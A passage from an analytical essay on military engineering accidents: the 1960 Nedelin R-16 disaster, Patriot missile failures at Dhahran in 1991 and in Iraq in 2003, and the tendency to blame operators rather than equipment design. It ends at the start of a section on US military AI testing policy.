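The number of deaths depended mainly on how many people were near the missile when its engine started. On an empty pad, the same mistake would have destroyed a missile and a launch site and killed few people or none. The Space Review describes a similar accident in December 1960, when an American Titan I missile blew up as a crew lowered it into its silo in California. The blast left a huge crater but injured nobody. The US Air Force limited who could be near a fuelled rocket. The Soviet range had such a rule too, but the most senior man present ignored it.

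### How many died

| Deaths | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 74 | Official Soviet list of October 1960, counting only those killed at the pad |
| 78 | Russian state commission, 1994 |
| 92 | RussianSpaceWeb, from the official list and later deaths |
| 126 | Unnamed "other sources" cited by the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account |
| 300 | Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, as The Guardian reported in 1965 |

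The three lowest counts agree on 74 deaths at the pad. The 1994 commission added four people who died in hospital, while RussianSpaceWeb adds 16, plus two soldiers whose bodies were found outside the perimeter after officials had submitted the list. A total of about 90 therefore seems most likely, though the disagreement about hospital deaths is unresolved. A memorial notice from Russia's emergencies ministry (EMERCOM), *День, когда не стартуют ракеты* (2021), repeats the 74 and says only that "some" of the 49 injured died later. The figure of 126 may come from adding the dead and injured on the official list, though they total 123 and this is a guess. Penkovsky's figure of 300 exceeds the estimated number of people near the missile.

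### The inquiry

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, to investigate, and his commission was at the pad by the next morning. Brezhnev told the staff that the commission would punish nobody, because "all guilty had been punished already". This may have encouraged witnesses to talk, but it also spared everyone above Nedelin. One of the investigators, Dmitry Ustinov, oversaw the arms industry and had pressed for a silo version of the R-16 earlier that year.

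The commission named the control system's design as the direct cause, since it allowed the valve to open during launch preparations. It added that the fire would not have happened if the crew had reset the sequencer before switching on the batteries, and that the managers had been too confident in the missile's safety. The conclusions that RussianSpaceWeb quotes do not mention the anniversary. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the main cause was a flaw in the whole system of safety management, which it traces to cultural and political values. That explains more, because a better valve circuit would not have cleared people from the launch pad.

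The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch operations, and better safety measures. It also wanted the pad rebuilt within 10 to 15 days and flights to begin in November. Sokolov, the general Nedelin had called a coward, took over as chairman of the test commission. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-16 intercontinental ballistic missile*, he made individuals responsible for technical problems and had crews document every operation in the assembly building. Boris Konoplev, the control system's chief designer, had died in the fire, and his replacement revised the system.

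### What the haste gained

The second R-16 flew on 2 February 1961. Boltenko calls the flight a success, but RussianSpaceWeb's launch log records that the second stage lost control and the missile crashed in Siberia, and the CIA also recorded a failure. The next three flights failed too, and the first roughly normal one came on 16 May. The log shows how the missile improved:

| Launches in 1961 | Number | Roughly normal flights |
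|---|---|---|
| 2 February to 13 August | 12 | 2 |
| 4 September to 28 October | 10 | 8 |

The Soviet military accepted the R-16 on 20 October 1961, before the last two of these flights, and put the first missiles on duty on 1 November. By 1965 it had 186 launchers for the R-16 and its silo version.

If July 1961 really was the original date for the first launch, rushing may have brought the missile into service several months early despite the disaster. Flight tests took about eight and a half months, so a July start would have meant acceptance around the end of March 1962. This comparison probably overstates the time saved, because missiles with a better-tested control system might have needed fewer flights.

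The refusal to drain the missile is much harder to defend. Boltenko estimated that a replacement could have been ready in late November at the earliest. The first flight came ten weeks later than that, and by then the programme had lost its control-system designer, two of Yangel's deputies and the officer in charge of the tests. The first four missiles to fly all failed, despite three months of improvements, so the October launch would probably have failed even if the engine hadn't started early. Khrushchev would probably not have had his present whether or not they drained the missile.

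The Soviet Union had a military reason to replace the R-7 quickly, but no military reason to meet the deadline of 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The rule for fielding first weighs testing time against the use that units lose while they wait, but the replacement was a year from service, so units had no use of it to lose. The pressure came from rivalry with the United States, rivalry between Soviet designers, and the political importance of the anniversary. The weekly magazine Ogonyok published the first official account in April 1989 and blamed the race to catch up with the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*. That is only part of the explanation, since no American action depended on the anniversary.

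### Secrecy

The Soviet news agency announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and officials advised the victims' families to say the same of their relatives. The secrecy did harm on the first night, when officials refused to tell the hospital which chemical had poisoned the patients until doctors had demanded to know several times.

The CIA found no sign of an air crash on that date, but it noticed a surge of flights between the range and Dnepropetrovsk, where Yangel's missiles came from. An informant described an order for 60 or 70 aluminium caskets. By 1965 the agency had correctly guessed which missile had exploded. Other outsiders had to rely on rumours, including one about a nuclear engine. The exiled scientist Zhores Medvedev wrote of a "moon rocket", according to Encyclopedia Astronautica.

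People at the range could learn about the disaster and its lessons from colleagues, but engineers elsewhere had no published report to study. Boltenko, who arrived at the range in 1964, saw the mass grave and heard the story from a former classmate, who warned him not to repeat it. On 24 October 1963 a fire in an R-9 silo at the same range killed eight people, after kerosene and oxygen vapour had built up from fuelling the day before. Accidents at Plesetsk, a range in northern Russia, killed another 57 in 1973 and 1980, most of them when a rocket exploded during fuelling with its launch crew close by. No one can show that an open report on the R-16 would have prevented these deaths, and the 1963 fire happened at the range where people knew the most about the disaster.

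## The Patriot system, 1984 to 2003

The US Army began issuing the Patriot air defence missile to its units in January 1984, so the system was not new when it failed. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran did not fire at an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews firing at missiles that did not exist shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases somebody already knew of the fault, and haste played only a small part.

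### How a battery chooses a target

Engineers designed the Patriot to protect Western Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. A battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station in a van. The radar sends out pulses, and each echo gives an object's position. The computer works out the object's height, speed and direction from a series of these positions, called a track.

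The computer then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. It compares the track's flight profile with stored criteria and checks for a reply to an identification signal, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of one of the 2003 shootdowns. This "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal is a coded question that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. In 2003 all coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and an encrypted code, Mode 4, also existed. A friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment gives no answer, just as an enemy would.

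In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, reproduces a ten-step scale of automation on which these modes seem to be only one step apart. But that step matters a great deal, because an operator who is confused or slow prevents a shot in semi-automatic mode and permits one in automatic.

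The Patriot's main contractor reportedly adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. One of the contractor's engineers told this to Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for over 35 years and recalls the conversation in his memoir, *Patriot Wars*. In a nuclear war, hitting the wrong object would hardly have mattered, but the Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies suggested that its logic was too "brittle" for ambiguous cases there. The Army initially instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

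### From aircraft to missiles

From 1988 the Army upgraded the Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well. In 1991 Iraq's Scuds came in at about five times the speed of sound, too fast for crews to work through each step by hand, so operators switched the system to automatic mode. Afterwards the Army said the Patriot had shot down nearly every Scud, but outside analysts later disputed this.

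Hawley thinks this apparent triumph made the Army complacent. Crews kept using the automatic mode against missiles, while the Army gave them less training and staffed the control stations with less experienced people. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of supervising automated air defences and urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but he says he "got nowhere".

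### The clock error at Dhahran

The Patriot's designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and ports. By 25 February 1991, Alpha Battery, which protected Dhahran Air Base, had been running for more than 100 hours.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains why that mattered. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missible would be next and examined only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The computer treated the object as a Scud if it appeared there, and otherwise the system lost track of it.

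The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the software had to convert into seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, and the computer could hold only 24 bits. GAO's figures match a tenth cut off after 23 binary places:

- value stored for one tenth: 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046
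- error per tick of the clock: about 0.0000000954 seconds
- ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million
- error after 100 hours: about 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
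| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

(The distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, somewhat more than the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives for a Scud.)

If every calculation had used the same slightly wrong clock, the error would have cancelled out when the computer subtracted one time from another. The usual explanation for why it didn't is that programmers had corrected the time conversion in only some parts of the software.

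The Army learned about the shift from Israel, whose crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to do this for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. The Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50 percent. Because the shift grows steadily with time, a battery would be unable to track Scuds after 20 hours (8 × 50/20), but according to GAO, the Army never did this calculation.

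| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Israeli data reach the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama |
| 16 February | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 February | The office warns users about "very long run times" without saying how long is too long |
| 24 February | The software reaches Saudi Arabia, according to Army documents |
| 25 February | The Scud hits the barracks |
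| 26 February | The software reaches Dhahran, according to GAO |

The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which relies on Army papers that the Associated Press obtained, reports that no alert went out. GAO's later account of a message on 21 February is probably right, but the message was too vague to help anyone. A crew could have cleared the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, so the simplest remedy, as with the Mark 14's depth error, was to tell the users. Officials left this advice out of the message because they assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to need it.

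The Army's investigators thought that the clock error was the most likely cause but that nobody would know for sure. GAO, which checked the program code itself, had no doubt that the error was the cause.

The hurried software work did no harm here. Programmers had a correction ready five days after the Israeli data arrived, and they changed the Patriot's software six times during the campaign. But in the seven years since 1984, nobody had tested a battery by running it for a long time, and the Army did so only after the war.

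### Three incidents in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the aircraft began to descend, a nearby Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery got no reply to its IFF signal, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The missile killed both airmen.

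The Ministry of Defence found a long list of contributory causes:

- The stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that set off no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could have tried Mode 1 as well as Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.
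- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

According to the Ministry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the Ministry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's path changed.

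Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

By then commanders had changed the procedure to prevent another shootdown. Batteries left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director, who controlled the fight from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

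The missile was a PAC-3, the newest type, which uses its own seeker to find its target. It found no ballistic missile and instead destroyed a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley says that the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it in the heat of the moment. A safeguard that commanders had adopted a few days earlier therefore helped to cause the second shootdown. An Army board later proposed a reprimand for the director.

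### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Patriot did well at its main task in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending. Eight engagements were clear successes and the other was a probable one, and none of the missiles did any damage. This was a much better result than at Dhahran, though the missiles were easier targets in some respects because they were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight.

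American batteries fired on eleven targets, the nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were fratricide. *Machine Failing* counts three in twelve, or 25 percent, by including the F-16 incident, but no Patriot fired in that case. Because there were only eleven engagements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 2 to 52 percent.

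Both shootdowns happened during about 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. One friendly aircraft lost per 20,500 flights sounds like a tiny error rate, but with only nine real targets in the same sky, even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the shots. The table assumes that a battery fires on every real missile and, by mistake, on a small fraction of the friendly flights:

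| Chance of firing on a friendly flight | Friendly aircraft fired on, per 41,000 flights | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31 percent |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4 percent |
| 1 in 410,000 | 0.1 | 1 percent |

The danger to an aircraft that came near a battery was higher than one in 20,500, because many flights never came near one. But each flight could pass several batteries, and each pass gave a computer another chance to make an error. If every flight had passed each of the roughly 60 batteries once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances. The Board also put that number in the millions.

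The automatic mode was meant for a heavy missile attack, in which the same error rate would have mattered far less. If there had been 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, two friendly aircraft would have been 0.2 percent of the engagements. The Patriot was as accurate in Iraq as it would have been in such an attack, but there were 4,000 times as many friendly flights as enemy missiles, and its software, displays and training did not take that into account.

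The Board criticised three things. Mode 4 identification "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Batteries were isolated because the Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably combine their data. The system also ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust it. The Board wanted operators to have more control and aircraft to have safe corridors for flying home.

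### Too much trust in the computer

After the war Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found that the Patriot community had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Training consisted largely of drills with expected answers. Hawley calls the result automation bias, in which the person meant to check a machine's recommendation relies on it too much.

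Automation bias partly explains the Tornado shootdown, since the Patriot crew accepted the computer's classification, but they had very little to check it against. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT engineering thesis, points out that the battery depended on Mode 4 alone for identification, and it failed. A more sceptical crew would have had no better information and could only have waited, which might have killed them if the missile had been real.

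It explains the F/A-18 shootdown even less well. The tactical director wanted a person to decide whether to fire, and did not realise that his order would let the system fire automatically. He needed a display that clearly showed the system's mode, or an order with only one possible meaning.

The more basic failure was that people had found these problems and not dealt with them. According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had shown that the computer misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. He also criticizes his own profession, the Army's human-factors specialists, who had studied the Patriot for 20 years. Many of the problems that mattered in 2003 had begun to show up in their results, yet they kept evaluating it much as they would a manually operated weapon, by its controls and displays and by questionnaires. When tests revealed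 problems, officials tended to call them training issues to fix later, and usually nobody fixed them.

Hawley has a stake in his account, because it vindicates his own earlier warning. But the Board reached similar conclusions about the identification signals and the crews' trust in the software, and the British inquiry faulted the same training.

Some of the work was also rushed. *Machine Failing* cites GAO's finding that, in an earlier round of Patriot development, the Army went ahead with production although tests had "identified major problems". In 2003 the battery that shot down the Tornado went to war without its communications equipment, and the standby procedure was hurriedly improvised. But the Army had twelve years between the wars to fix the system's problems. It ran the tests and then did too little about the results, unlike the Bureau of Ordnance, which had hardly tested its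 torpedo.

### Was software development to blame?

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces the 2003 shootdowns to the way the Army bought software. Under the Pentagon's "waterfall" process, a fixed sequence of stages from requirements to use, soldiers usually didn't try a system until it was too expensive to redesign. Ding argues that the process also led to confusing controls and kept developers from learning how soldiers would really use the system.

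Hawley told Ding in an interview that an insect could land on one of the Patriot's early control panels and change the settings. The Army had already spent its money, so it issued the panel anyway.

Ding's other cases include the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's radar system showed the airliner's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare readings to work that out. They reported that it was descending when it was climbing. Years earlier, an engineer with combat experience on a similar system had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would have shown this directly. Similarly, after the destroyer John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to the ship's touch screens.

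The theory fits Dhahran in one respect, since developers who had watched crews in the Gulf would have known that the crews left the computer on for days. But the programmers of 1991 were changing the software in response to reports from the field, not following a slow sequence of stages. Their correction failed because transport was slow and the warning was vague.

The Tornado case fits Ding's argument poorly. The IFF fault was in the aircraft, and the missing codes and communications equipment were not software faults. Ding says that the Board found fault with identification technology "developed by Raytheon", the Patriot's main contractor, but the Board's public summary does not name Raytheon as the maker or describe the problem as a Patriot software fault. The Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles are a better example, because crews in Kuwait could have told the developers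 that Iraq's missiles were the only ones that mattered there.

Ding also considers two rival theories. He thinks the ghost tracks that led to the F/A-18's loss look like a normal accident, an unforeseen interaction inside a complex system, but he notes that they played no part in the loss of the Tornado. He doubts that the training favoured by scholars of high reliability organisations would have helped much, since operators had little time or information to overrule the computer. The British finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado is evidence against this view, because training can teach crews when to hold fire.

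The American armed forces bought most of their software through the waterfall process, including systems that caused no accidents, so the process cannot by itself explain why the Patriot failed and others did not. Ding shows convincingly that some of the Patriot's faults began years before its first use in combat. The faults lasted until 2003 because the Army did not act on them, and it might have neglected them under another method of development too.

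### Repairs after the war

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the areas the Patriots guarded. The restriction may have prevented further shootdowns, but it was risky, because the one Scud that got through at Dhahran had killed nine times as many people as the two shootdowns.

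The Army then rewrote the software and tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in the van to a larger command post. According to Hawley's 2007 report on the trial, crews had completed their training events without reaching the expected standard, and fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The formal request to issue the software mostly left out these problems. Ten years later, Hawley credited the Army with teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but wrote that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

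Hawley is also less confident than the Defense Science Board that giving operators more control will be enough. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within seconds, and against a large salvo of missiles they would have to leave most of the work to the computer. He wants crews to train longer on difficult cases and to stay in the job long enough to become expert, which the Army's normal rotation prevents.

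Other air defences have mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft since then. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members survived.

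## Operators blamed for faults in the equipment

The Army's habit of calling the Patriot's faults training issues has older parallels. American officials leaned towards blaming operator error, rather than the equipment's design, in the cases of submarine captains in 1942, pilots throughout the Second World War and an air defence officer after 2003. Officials also blamed welders, who built ships rather than operating them, but whose work was likewise the easiest to see. The welders did deserve part of the blame, but in all four episodes some evidence against the design already existed when officials began to blame people.

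### Submarine captains

According to an article by a former commander of the American submarine force, published by the Council of American Ambassadors, several senior ordnance officers blamed the crews for every torpedo fault. They defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". In the first battles of the war, the submarine Sargo fired 13 torpedoes and hit nothing. Some discouraged captains asked to be relieved.

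A record like Sargo's is hard to interpret. If a competent captain with sound torpedoes hits with one shot in three, and the shots are independent, he will miss 13 times in a row about once in 200 tries, since (2/3)^13 is roughly 0.005. Real shots are not independent, because one wrong estimate of a ship's speed can spoil a whole salvo, so the true chance is higher. Such a run suggests that something was wrong, but either a bad captain or bad torpedoes would produce the same record.

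The Bureau of Ordnance had better evidence than the captains did. Three months before the Bureau's team blamed the crews at Pearl Harbor, its station at Newport had found signs that the torpedoes ran too deep. Rear Admiral Lockwood later measured the fault with a net, a test that did not depend on anyone's aim.

Crew errors did cause some failures. Torpedoes sometimes circled, leapt in and out of the water, ran without their fuel lighting, or did not run at all. According to the Council's article, these failures were infrequent and generally came from poor preparation or faulty adjustment. The Bureau's mistake was to blame crews for every failure.

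### Welders

The Board of Investigation blamed faulty workmanship alone for a quarter of the fractures, which is 626 of the 2,504 that UNC Charlotte reports.

The Board attributed all the rest to design, or to design and workmanship together, and none to the brittle steel. It was presumably sorting the fractures by what had started them, and the steel then allowed cracks from either source to spread. If so, some of the 626 fractures would have stayed small in tougher plate. "Workmanship" also covers more than the welders' carelessness. The incentive pay and poor supervision that Thompson blamed were managers' decisions.

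Still, 626 fractures is a lot, and clearing the welders entirely would have been wrong. The Board could divide the blame because it did not belong to the shipyards and had records from all of them. Replies from ships' masters also pointed early on to cold weather, which was outside the welders' control.

### Pilots

In 1940 the War Department blamed most of the Army's fatal flying accidents on human error and hardly any on faulty material. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022), an Air Force magazine article, describes how Alphonse Chapanis came to doubt this way of assigning blame. Chapanis was the first military research psychologist at the Army's Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field, Ohio. During the war, well-trained pilots kept crashing P-47 fighters and B-25 and B-17 bombers on landing, although nothing on the aircraft had broken.

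Chapanis examined the cockpits and found that the flap control in these aircraft sat next to an almost identical control for the landing gear. Pilots used the two in sequence, and after landing they raised the flaps, which are hinged surfaces on the wings. A tired or hurried pilot would reach for the flap control and retract the wheels instead. On the C-47 transport, the two controls were farther apart and worked differently, and its pilots did not make this mistake.

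That comparison is the strongest evidence in the case. The C-47's pilots came from the same air force and the same war, so poor discipline or training can't easily explain why they were immune. (They did fly a different kind of mission, often under less strain.)

Manufacturers could not easily move the controls apart on existing aircraft, according to UX Magazine. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing-gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so pilots could tell them apart by touch. Walsh says this virtually eliminated the confusion on the B-17, but she gives no accident counts.

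After the war Paul Fitts, who headed the laboratory's psychology branch, and Captain Richard Jones used interviews and written reports to collect 460 errors that pilots had made with cockpit controls, which they analyzed in a 1947 study. In about half of them the pilot had operated the wrong control. Nearly a fifth were errors of adjustment, such as moving a control too far or too slowly. In others the pilot forgot a control or could not reach it. Practically all pilots, "regardless of experience or skill", said they sometimes made such errors.

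A companion study, Fitts and Jones (1947), in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, did the same for 270 errors in reading instruments and signals:

| Type of error | Share (percent) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading several pointers, or a pointer with a rotating dial | 18 | Reading the altimeter 1,000 feet wrong |
| Reversing an indication | 17 | Taking a bank to one side for a bank to the other |
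| Misunderstanding a signal | 14 | Taking "raise flaps" for "retract landing gear" |
| Failing to see the markings clearly | 14 | Dirt, worn paint or bad lighting |
| Reading the wrong instrument | 13 | Confusing the engine-speed and manifold-pressure gauges |
| Trusting an instrument that was not working | 9 | A dead flight indicator |
| Misreading a scale | 6 | Taking an 8 on the compass for 8 degrees instead of 80 |
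| Illusions | 5 | Bodily sensations that contradict the instruments |
| Forgetting to check | 4 | Not looking at the fuel gauge before take-off |

The 1,000-foot altimeter error made up 36 cases, or 13 percent of the total. Pilots made it because they had to combine the readings of more than one pointer.

Fitts and Jones accepted only detailed accounts from the pilot who had made the error or from an eyewitness, and collected them anonymously, which probably made people franker. But the accounts do not show how often pilots made each mistake, because nobody knows how often they read the same dial correctly. Pilots who died after misreading an altimeter could not reply, so the deadliest errors may be under-represented. Each error's share of the accounts does show which mistakes kept recurring. Fitts and Jones predicted that better design could remove most of them, but said that this would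 first take a great deal of research.

Later work gives some support to Fitts and Jones's categories of control error. A conference paper, *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989), asked people similar questions about driving cars and using computers. The control errors in the two activities were very similar. The categories of instrument error applied less well.

### The tactical director

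The Army board that investigated the loss of the F/A-18 in April 2003 recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not stop the engagement after the missile was launched, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

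It isn't clear that the director received one. A spokeswoman for US Central Command said in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). General John Abizaid, who led the command, had asked for a review of the findings, and the recommendation may have been dropped during that review. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

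Central Command's public summary and Hawley's account differ about what went wrong. According to the summary, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, their agreement made them more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. Hawley blames a false track, caused by interference, and an order that accidentally fired a missile. The summary attributes the error to people and does not explain why they were fooled. If Hawley is right about the interference, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a missile, because nearby radars could produce the same false track.

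The evidence against the system was old by then. Hawley had written a paper on automated air defences in 1992, and he reports that a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. The paper mostly summarised published research, so the Army could have found the same warnings elsewhere.

### Why the blame falls on users

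The organisation that designed the equipment often also investigates it. The Bureau of Ordnance had developed the torpedo, controlled the test range and judged the complaints. Its officers may well have been sincere, since people who have worked on a device for 15 years have good reason to believe in it.

The last action before an accident is the easiest to see. Everyone could see a pilot retract his wheels on the runway, but the decision to put two similar levers side by side had been made years earlier, and nobody had thought of it as a safety decision. Hindsight also makes an operator's mistake look more obvious. The board that studied the F/A-18 shootdown knew that the track was an aircraft, so the signs of that stood out, but the director had to weigh them against others that pointed to a missile.

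The division of professional work made this worse, because it left nobody responsible for a lever that worked perfectly but misled its users. Engineers dealt with broken parts, and other people selected and trained pilots. Fitts (1947), in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, wrote that engineers knew they should design for the user but mostly lacked the data, while psychologists studied how to pick and train men for existing equipment. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, added that psychologists had usually accepted the engineer's work as a "fait accompli".

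Fitts also uses arithmetic to show why "human error" can be an accurate label but a poor guide to repairs. If the person's errors and the machine's are unrelated, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. When the person contributes 50 units and the machine 10, the total is √(50² + 10²), or about 51. A mechanically perfect machine would reduce it only to 50. Nearly all the possible improvement has to come from reducing the person's error, and a machine that is easier to use can do that as well as training can.

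*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a system fails, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, despite having had little power to prevent the failure, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of the paper's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

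Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She criticizes newspapers, which worked from press releases by the plant's managers and regulators, for leading with human error and mentioning the control room's design only at the end. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the equipment was good enough "except for human failures".

Her examples show that this can happen but not how often. Among the military episodes, the Bureau's treatment of the captains matches the pattern closely, though the Bureau did not keep its reputation for long. The tactical director's case fits less well if Central Command really let the matter drop.

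### What a wrong finding costs

An organisation that blames its users stops looking for a fault in the equipment. After the team at Pearl Harbor blamed the crews, the Bureau took nearly seven months to concede the depth error, while submarines kept firing torpedoes that ran too deep.

Blame can also discourage the reports that would reveal a fault. A pilot who expects a reprimand for pulling the wrong lever has reason to say that the landing gear collapsed. Fitts and Jones got hundreds of accounts by promising anonymity.

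The usual remedy for a supposed user error is more training, which takes time and may not work. If pilots at every level of experience misread an altimeter, choosing better pilots will not help much.

### When the user really is at fault

Blaming the system can also go too far. Lande (2012), in slides for a seminar of test pilots, quotes the psychologist James Reason's view that errors are symptoms of "latent conditions" in the whole system. But nearly every mistake has some earlier cause, so always blaming that cause would excuse anyone. Some torpedomen did prepare their weapons badly, and some welders did make bad joints. Clearing them of blame would have left those faults uncorrected too.

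A practical test is whether other trained people make the same mistake with the same equipment. If they do, replacing one person won't end it, but that doesn't prove the equipment is to blame, because they may all have had the same bad training, as Patriot crews had. Telling bad equipment from bad training requires comparing similar people using different equipment, as with the B-17 and the C-47.

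| Episode | Did other trained people have the same trouble? | What happened with different equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Captains | Yes, at bases in Australia and Hawaii | Lighter firing pins cured the duds |
| Welders | Yes, ships from every yard cracked | Ships with riveted gunwale bars did not fail |
| Pilots | Yes, at every level of experience | C-47 pilots avoided the error, and shaped knobs nearly ended it elsewhere |
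| Tactical director | Yes, similar mistakes recurred in later tests | No clean comparison, because the Army changed software, training and procedures together |

The test works best for errors that happen often. Pilots landed thousands of times, so a pattern could emerge, but the Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft in 2003. When accidents are rare, investigators have to provoke the error in exercises. They can design these exercises because, according to Hawley, his profession is good at predicting which kinds of error will occur, though very weak at predicting when or how many.

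## Speed and testing in the US military's adoption of AI

The US military has used AI to pick out possible targets since 2017. For most of that time its official policy was to test AI carefully, because soldiers would not use a tool they did not trust. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth put speed first. Nobody has publicly traced an accident to a test skipped because of this change, though outsiders would probably not hear about every such accident.

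### From Project Maven to the 2026 strategy

Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project, began in 2017, and units in the Middle East were using an early version of its software by the end of that year. The software finds objects in images and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review dated 14 October 2026 by GAO, the congressional auditor.

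The rules came later, beginning with the ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary issued a memo with six "tenets" of what the department calls Responsible AI. Under these tenets, project teams were to verify that AI works, monitor it in use and write the principles into each project's requirements, among other things. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort".

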